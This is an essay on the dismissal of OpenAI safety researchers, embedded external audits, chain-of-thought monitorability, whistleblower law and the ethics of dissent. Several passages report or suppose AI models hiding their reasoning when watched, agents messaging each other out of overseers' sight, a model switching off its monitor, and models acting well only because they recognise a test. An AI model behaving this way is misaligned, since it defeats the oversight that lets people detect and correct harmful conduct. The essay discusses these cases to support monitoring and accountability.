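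Wang's account should be the easiest to check. She says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox and looked no different from her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident. OpenAI should have her request to the IT department, her message to the executive, and a log of what she opened. If those records show that she opened one email and reported it promptly, dismissing her for that alone would be very harsh, but her explanation fails if they show that she opened many.

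Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had not identified the policies it was relying on, even when TechCrunch asked. The company also had not named the outside organisation or described the information. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and say the company never raised this with them.

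The researchers denied leaking the design details behind The Information's September 1 article about GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. They said the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Their account is plausible. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hurried to correct misunderstandings after the leak because these might have set off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Someone who wanted to prevent that race had little reason to reveal that OpenAI might already have entered it.

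Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". All three had posted in September about pacing or safety, and two had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company. But hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition on pacing without losing their jobs, so holding such views was not enough to get someone dismissed. Before anyone outside the company knew what the three had shared, Representative Greg Casar wrote that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". His suspicion was a good reason to demand records, as he said he would, but neither the claim of pretext nor OpenAI's claim of misconduct has been tested.

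The researchers addressed their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, asked for policy changes rather than their jobs back, and published no technical secrets.

The case resembles Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, which also followed an internal investigation into an alleged leak that the company did not describe publicly, as Silicon UK reported at the time. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. But Korbak's job required him to talk to outside investigators, while Aschenbrenner chose to ask outsiders for comments.

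### Why they wanted auditors inside the company

The researchers recommended that OpenAI let safety auditors work inside the company, and hoped it would keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The Hugging Face investigation shows why it matters how much access evaluators have.

METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI, according to Nolan. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that the company had set the terms and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had exchanged messages for weeks. Even a thorough audit of one week's records may not reveal when the trouble began or how far it spread.

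Someone with an employee's access could read staff discussions, notice that engineers were worried about an earlier incident, and ask them about it. An outsider who can only request particular files has to know what to ask for. But each additional person with broad access could also leak research secrets or be tricked by a hacker. A company can reduce that risk by having auditors work on its premises, using its machines, without deciding in advance which problems they may look for.

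### Models that people can no longer monitor

The researchers' second recommendation was that frontier companies should not make their models any harder to monitor while they rely on monitoring for safety.

Many current models work through a problem in written steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. A person or another program can read these steps. If an agent writes that it will get a better score by breaking into another computer, a monitor has a chance to stop it. Investigators can also read the text after an accident to work out what the agent was trying to do.

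Some model designs let more of the reasoning happen in the network's internal numbers, where there are no words to read. A model can also learn to leave incriminating steps out of its written reasoning. According to Blumenthal, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. He also cited researchers who had warned that technical changes in Astra could make it harder to repeat an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack.

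Korbak had been looking for the cause of that decline. He and his co-authors wrote that nobody yet knows how to safely develop models that people can't monitor. They argued that if a company can't tell whether a model is planning something harmful, it has to treat the model as though it might be. This argument doesn't assume that an unreadable model would be hostile. The limit would be unnecessary if there were a reliable way to check a model without reading its reasoning.

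One objection is that the written steps do not always reflect what led a model to its answer, so a harmless-looking chain of thought proves little. That is a reason not to rely on monitoring alone, but an incriminating chain of thought is still worth catching. A harder objection is that if designs that are difficult to monitor turn out to be more capable, a company that refuses to use them could lose business to one that accepts the risk. The researchers therefore wanted companies to accept the limit together, which is why Balesni's work involved so many conversations outside OpenAI.

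### How much OpenAI's leaders agreed

Pachocki had already said publicly that the ability to monitor a chain of thought was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", a remark the researchers quote in their letter. He also said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that, ten days after Altman's promise about access, OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training, not only before launch, but named no partner and set no terms. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the dismissed employees' recommendations.

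OpenAI's leaders therefore did not reject the researchers' judgment about the danger, but the two sides may have agreed less than it seemed. The researchers asked the company to stop making its models harder to monitor, whereas OpenAI endorsed what it called the "ethos" of their letter about monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny. A company can endorse an ethos and still release a model that is somewhat harder to monitor than the last. The public statements don't show whether OpenAI would accept a firm limit.

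They also disagreed about who could share information with METR. OpenAI was willing to let METR investigate but wanted to decide what METR learned. Korbak thought "close communication" with the investigators was essential to building trust. The company had a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and inviting an evaluator does not entitle every employee to send it whatever seems relevant. But investigators who receive only approved answers depend on the judgment of the company they are investigating.

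The researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would be useful whichever side is right about the dismissals, because staff would know when they needed permission and the company could not easily start treating normal conduct as misconduct.

### The November pilot

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ:

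- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce is spending six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
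- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's tests missed.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. An employee who had watched three colleagues lose their jobs over information would probably hesitate to contact the team.

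The terms include some protection for the assessors' independence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.

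Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied to critics that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. So far, the dismissals have not ended METR's work, despite fears that they would, and its new assignment is broader than its six-day visit in the summer. But METR clearly has less access than an employee, so the fear of restrictions was partly right, although no public evidence shows that the dismissals caused the restrictions.

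### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws limit how employers may punish people who report wrongdoing or danger at work. In Nolan's article, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI explains that Californian law protects employees who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who disclose it to private outsiders or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He took no position on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared.

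The most specific American law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, a threshold meant to cover frontier companies. Its whistleblower section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni would very probably have qualified, and Wang probably would have too, because she worked on safety cases. Coxon worked on making models more capable and probably would not have qualified. An older Californian law protects employees in any job, but only if they report a suspected breach of the law.

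Under SB 53 an employee may report two kinds of problem:

- Activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. These include help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, and a model evading its developer's control.
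- A breach of SB 53 itself. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a company for breaking its own published rules.

The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The Right to Warn signatories asked for something similar in 2024, but they also wanted a route to independent experts, which SB 53 does not protect.

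An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons without the report. This would matter if any of the three researchers had raised such a danger with a manager before being dismissed. Sharing a document with METR would not be protected, but the earlier internal report still would be, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person for the sharing alone.

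Congress has been considering wider protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. It would protect employees and contractors across the country, whether or not they worked on safety, if they reported a breach of federal law, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public, or a security weakness that might let somebody steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security was on that last subject. The protection would cover reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company with the power to act.

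The European Union protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive, which member countries have written into their own laws. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, but it mainly helps people who work in Europe. From August 2026, it also protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. A danger that breaks no rule is harder to report, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so can be a breach.

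Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model can switch off its monitor, and that her company plans to give the model access to outside computers anyway. She has logs that support her conclusion, and the danger is serious enough to meet each law's definition.

| What she does | California's SB 53 | The federal bill, if it passed | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports it to an authority | Protected if the authority is federal or California's attorney general | Protected | Protected if she reports a breach of EU law |
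| Sends an internal document to an outside research group without permission | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Publishes a post about it | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in limited circumstances |

The EU protects a public disclosure if the person has already reported the breach to an authority and received no appropriate response in time, usually within three months. It also protects one if the person reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the problem. Oddly, this can give a public post more protection than a private email to the experts most able to assess the problem.

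If her job includes sending material to the research group, she may not need a whistleblower law's protection, because she has the company's permission. Korbak relies on this argument. He and OpenAI disagree about how far his permission went, and whistleblower laws don't settle that question.

A public post that reveals nothing confidential is less risky, but SB 53 still wouldn't stop her employer from dismissing her for it. Anthropic's tolerance, not SB 53, allowed Evan Hubinger to tell the public that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

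To qualify for protection under SB 53, the researcher needs "reasonable cause to believe" that she is reporting a danger or breach that the law covers. EU law similarly requires that she had reasonable grounds to think her information was true when she reported it. If she turns out to be wrong, for example because engineers later discover a backup monitor that would have caught the model, she is still protected as long as her belief was reasonable on the evidence she had.

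Her belief could be reasonable even if ten of her colleagues read the same logs and concluded that the model was safe. But their reasons might matter. If one of them had shown her the backup monitor working before she made the report, she would find it much harder to argue that her alarm was still reasonable.

A sincere fear does not always meet the test. Lemoine sincerely believed that LaMDA was a person, but sentience is not in itself a danger that SB 53 covers. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is a large enough danger for the law, but he would have needed to connect it to something specific his employer was doing.

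## When acting against expert colleagues is justified

Whistleblower laws require an employee's belief to be reasonable, but they don't specify how much she should doubt it when ten colleagues read the same logs and disagree. Philosophers call this problem "peer disagreement", where peers are people who have the same evidence and are about as good at judging it.

### How far to move towards an equal

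Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. In past disagreements, each has been right equally often. This time one gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely, because neither has any reason, apart from the disagreement itself, to think the other made a mistake.

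Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same "equal weight view" with an example about horse races. Two equally good judges watch a series of close finishes and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose each could reasonably stay 70 percent sure of being right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, either could conclude that the other had made about 70 of the mistakes and was the worse judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga finds that absurd, so he concludes that each should be only 50 percent sure.

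Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a 30 percent chance of some danger, but two researchers misread it and say 70 and 90 percent. Under the equal weight view, they should settle on 80 percent, and that belief seems to count as reasonable even though both were wrong about the evidence. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what they should believe depends on both the original evidence and how each of them judged it. Someone who read the evidence correctly can therefore move less than halfway toward the other's estimate.

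Kelly still thinks the better reasoner should take other people's views into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it separately to several colleagues, all of whom call it unsound. They are wrong, but she should become less confident, because bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. Today she could check the proof in Lean, but a researcher who fears that AI will escape human control has no similar program for checking that judgment.

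This makes Kelly's view hard to apply from inside a dispute, since both sides will believe they reasoned better. It works best when one side can show its evidence. OpenAI's exit agreement was a contract that anyone could read, so it should outweigh any number of assurances that the company would never use equity to silence people. A strong impression formed while chatting with LaMDA should count for little. Most estimates of the chance of extinction also rest heavily on intuition, so the equal weight view seems the safer guide for those.

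Real colleagues are seldom exact peers. In another of Christensen's examples, someone who remembers eating bacon and eggs for breakfast need not defer to a friend who guesses it was cereal. A dissenter who has seen something his colleagues have not should therefore show it to them, if possible, before counting their disagreement as evidence that he is wrong. The OpenAI employees who demanded Sam Altman's return, for example, had not seen the directors' file on him.

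Elga adds that people in deep disputes rarely regard each other as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has no reason to give Beth's view of abortion equal weight. This explains how people can hold convictions without being irrational, but it can also be an easy excuse for ignoring disagreement. A researcher who trusts only people who already fear AI, or only people who don't, will rarely meet a disagreement he has to take seriously.

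It helps to judge people by standards that don't depend on the disputed question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested for choosing between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

Dissenters' interests, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment firm or Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, need the same scrutiny as their colleagues' shares.

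### When nine colleagues count as one

Elga thinks that if 99 peers have independently reached the opposite answer, their judgment should swamp a person's own assessment. Kelly agrees that enough independent peers can outweigh almost any evidence, but warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who studied philosophy at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who studied it at Harvard rejected it. Counting the people on each side would mostly measure how many students each department had taught.

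*Belief dependence* (2019) proposes asking whether the experts' agreement was predictable. If it was certain in advance that 20 experts would agree, their shared opinion counts as only one. In practice agreement is seldom certain, so the opinions of 20 colleagues usually count for more than one opinion but less than 20 independent ones. *When experts disagree* (2006) also holds that an opinion that depends on others can add something. For example, a colleague who accepts a safety review after checking its figures adds support for it, because he might have found a mistake.

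People can also make the same error without talking to each other. *Independent opinions* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four meanings of independence and shows that the right one depends on what causes people's opinions, including evidence they all see. At a frontier company, a whole team may rely on one set of test results. If the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, everyone who trusted the results will make the same error.

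Pay has a similar effect. Employees who own shares in the same company all have a reason to hope its products are safe. Averaging their opinions cancels out random errors but not a bias they have in common.

Self-selection can be harder to notice. Suppose 200 researchers are qualified for a project and half of them think it is too dangerous to work on. Those 100 turn down the job and the company hires the others. A new employee who starts to worry will find 100 well-informed colleagues who disagree with him, although the field is evenly split.

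Self-selection can also exaggerate fear. Anthropic attracted people who were already worried about AI, so it was partly predictable that they would agree it is dangerous. A dissenter whose five supporters all learned the argument on the same forum should give their agreement less weight than that of five people who reached the same view independently.

### A worked example

One researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model will cause serious harm. Her nine colleagues each put it at 2 percent. If all ten opinions are independent and equally good, the average is (30 + 9 × 2) / 10, or 4.8 percent. But if the nine all rely on one review and so count as a single opinion, the average is (30 + 2) / 2, or 16 percent.

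A researcher whose colleagues reject her risk judgment has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can suspend judgment about a belief but not about an action. A doctor who keeps putting off an operation, for example, has in effect decided not to operate. Suppose that raising the alarm would prevent the harm, and that the benefit of preventing it is ten times the damage from a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of the harm, the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected damage when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9.1 percent).

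| Independent opinions the nine are worth | Average probability | Does acting pay? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 16% | Yes |
| 2 | 11.3% | Yes |
| 3 | 9.0% | No, but only just |
| 5 | 6.7% | No |
| 9 | 4.8% | No |

The researcher should act if her colleagues' agreement counts as one or two independent opinions, and hold back if it counts as three or more. She can start to work out which is the case, without settling who is right about the model, by asking each colleague what he read and whether he checked it.

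The result also depends on the method of averaging. Elga says his view does not generally require a simple average. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which for two opinions is the square root of their product. For opinions of 30 percent and 2 percent, that gives a probability of about 8.6 percent, just too low to justify acting. When the answer changes with the method, the case is close, and the researcher should look for more evidence if there is time.

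Her alarm may also fail to prevent the harm. If it has only a one in five chance of working, the expected benefit falls from ten to two, and she needs a probability above one in three. Her own estimate of 30 percent is then too low, even if she ignores her colleagues. A memo to her manager could still make sense. If it has the same chance of working but does only a twentieth as much damage when she is wrong, it is worth writing at any probability above about 2.4 percent, which is lower than the average of ten fully independent opinions.

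Disagreement about probability matters less when the stakes are very high. If preventing a harm would do 1,000 times as much good as a false alarm would do damage, acting is worthwhile once the harm is about 0.1 percent likely. A researcher whose colleagues put the probability at 2 percent could then justify acting even on their estimate. But someone could use this reasoning to defend almost any act by imagining a big enough disaster, so she also needs good reason to think that the act would reduce the danger and would not do great harm itself.

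### The unilateralist's curse

When any member of a group can take a step alone, the decision falls to whoever thinks most highly of it, and that person is likely to be overestimating its value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem among people who are trying to do good. Armstrong's reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), begins with the similar "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

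Suppose that speaking out would in fact do harm, with a value of −1. Each of ten people estimates its value, with an independent error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and speaks if the estimate is above zero. The calculation goes like this:

1. One person speaks by mistake only if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.159.
2. The chance that one person stays silent is therefore about 0.841.
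3. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.841¹⁰, or about 0.18.
4. The chance that at least one speaks is about 82 percent.

With four people, the chance that somebody speaks by mistake is about 50 percent, even though nobody in the model is selfish or leans towards speaking. But the model assumes that people's errors are independent. If the nine colleagues in the worked example count as one opinion, there are only two independent judgments, and the chance is about 29 percent.

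One remedy is for each person to require a larger expected benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues consider four people deciding whether to take an initiative that is as likely to be good as bad, and whose possible values vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. They calculate that each person should act only if their own estimate of its value is above 1. The chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 then falls from about 50 percent to 9 percent, while the chance that somebody takes a step worth +1 is still about 94 percent. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that people can avoid the curse if they allow for their own fallibility.

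Bostrom and colleagues also suggest imagining a majority vote among everyone who could act, and following the likely result. Under their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", dissenters can still believe that the majority is wrong.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, raises an objection to letting a majority vote decide whether to act. Most of the people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might need to include outsiders, who could have wanted to know what the documents said. They also accept that their rule could make things worse in a group that already discourages people from acting alone.

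The unilateralist's curse is the risk that, when any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the case for acting will do so. It is a bigger concern when dissent brings fame or a job offer than when dissent is penalised. Former OpenAI employees could at one time lose pay they had already earned if they criticised the company, so few would have done so on a whim.

It also matters whether others can undo a mistake. If a warning is wrong, colleagues can reply and the public can hear both sides. False warnings still waste attention and may make people ignore true ones, so the curse still applies to warnings, but in a milder form.

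Nobody can take back a published recipe for a dangerous virus or leaked model weights. In the 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism, which the few governments that knew it had each chosen to keep secret. Even an editor who was fairly sure that openness would help had reason to consider why they had all chosen secrecy.

A confidential report to a regulator is closer to a warning than to a leak, because the regulator can check it before anyone else sees it. A researcher who sends secrets to an outside safety group takes a larger risk, because everyone who receives the secrets must keep them secure.

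*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, observes that people often bring up the curse to try to stop others from acting. Managers at AI companies should be careful about using it that way, because it also applies to them. If several companies could build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger may build it first, and the result may be irreversible. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for a company to hold back than for an employee to keep quiet.

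### When whistleblowing is allowed and when it is a duty

Many people think whistleblowing needs a justification because it breaks a confidence or harms an employer. The claim that it is a duty is even harder to justify. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison.

Richard De George, a business ethicist, proposed the best-known set of conditions. On his view, an employee may go public if:

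1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to a superior.
3. The superior did nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if possible.

Going public becomes a duty if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
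5. There is good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

These conditions protect a company from employees who go to a journalist before telling their manager. But working through every internal route takes time, and it warns the people who may be causing the danger. The first condition is also hard to apply to AI, because many of the feared harms are forecasts. An employee can rarely show that a model *will* cause a disaster, only that it might. A more sensible condition would require a substantial probability of serious harm, and a higher probability when the disclosure itself could do damage.

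De George's fifth condition, that whistleblowers have good reason to expect success, rules out most duties to blow the whistle. Whistleblowers often suffer badly and fail to change anything, so few could have met it. The philosopher Michael Davis thought this was a sign that De George's account had the wrong foundation. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his view that the obligation comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm".

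On Davis's theory, employees have a duty to reveal what they learned through their work if they joined the organisation voluntarily, believe it is doing serious wrong, and believe their own work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. Those beliefs must be justified and true. The theory explains why an engineer who helped to build a dangerous product seems to owe the public more than a stranger does, and why the duty remains even when speaking out is unlikely to succeed.

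The complicity theory does not account well for people who are not involved. If a cleaner finds a report showing that a model is about to cause a disaster, he has contributed nothing to it, but it would be strange to say he may put the report back and do nothing. The theory also doesn't explain why governments protect whistleblowers, which they do mainly to prevent harm, not to help employees keep a clear conscience. Requiring the beliefs to be true is also a problem, because it means that someone with excellent but misleading evidence never had the duty she reasonably thought she had.

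Using both theories seems best. Anyone might have to speak to prevent harm, and complicity explains why some people should sacrifice more to do so. Oxford University Press also describes a third view, that whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. People exposed to a risk have some claim to know about it, but this view is too broad because it could also justify publishing a bomb design.

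### Lemoine, Kokotajlo and Coxon

Blake Lemoine should have given much more weight to other people's doubts, especially those of Margaret Mitchell, who had no reason to protect Google after it fired her. The unilateralist's curse also applies strongly, because hundreds of Google staff had talked with LaMDA, according to the company. If each of 300 people had a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it was sentient, there was about a 95 percent chance that at least one would. Lemoine took his concern to executives, as De George requires, but the harm he feared was mainly to LaMDA rather than to the public, and his evidence would not have convinced an impartial observer. Davis's theory gives him no duty to go public either, because his belief that Google was doing wrong was poorly justified.

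Daniel Kokotajlo had much less reason to defer, since the exit agreements meant that former colleagues' silence did not show what they thought. His refusal to sign revealed no technical secrets, and if his distrust was mistaken, OpenAI could answer it. Under De George's conditions, he was allowed to criticise the company because he had raised the danger with Altman, but he probably had no duty to because he had published no documents showing that OpenAI would mishandle AGI. A better explanation for why he might have felt bound to refuse is that signing would have made him complicit in hiding the agreement from the public.

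Jacob Coxon's colleagues mostly shared his fear, so the literature on peer disagreement gives him little reason to abandon it. He owed some weight to the views of people like Evan Hubinger on whether to stay, because they knew Anthropic's safety work far better, though their jobs also gave them different reasons to remain. His posts were warnings that others could answer, and several people did so the same day. De George would want him to have gone through Anthropic's internal channels first, and he is not known to have done so, but the company's leaders already knew the danger he described. Davis's theory applies to him more directly than to the other two because his work made models more capable. Under that theory, whether he had a duty to speak depends on whether racing to build such models is wrong, which people who agree about the danger still dispute.

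### Why the known cases give no success rate

It is tempting to count how many famous dissenters were right and use the result to judge the next one. But those dissenters are a small and unusual sample of everyone who worried. Suppose employees at an AI company raise 200 concerns in a year:

- In 120 cases, a colleague offers a reassuring explanation and the employee drops the matter.
- In 50 cases, managers confirm the problem and fix it.
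- In 25 cases, the employee stays worried but says nothing more, or leaves without explaining why.
- In 5 cases, the employee goes public, and 3 of them turn out to be right.

Outsiders see a success rate of 60 percent, but the true number of correct concerns could be from 53 to 198, because nobody outside knows how many of those dropped or kept quiet were justified. A company that listens well may look worse than one that doesn't, because if it fixes the real problems internally, the people who still go public will more often be mistaken.

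The public cases are also a biased sample of public dissent, because an accurate warning may become famous years later, while a mistaken post that nobody shares is forgotten. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember successful acts of defiance better than failed ones. Lemoine is an exception, but his claim was so strange that it would have made news whatever the evidence.

Exit agreements like the one OpenAI used until May 2024 keep other dissenters out of the count altogether.

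Companies could better estimate how often employees' concerns prove correct by recording each concern when an employee raises it, including those the employee later withdraws, and letting an outside body check what happened. The record would need the original wording and the evidence available at the time, because both sides may remember a concern differently once they know how it turned out.
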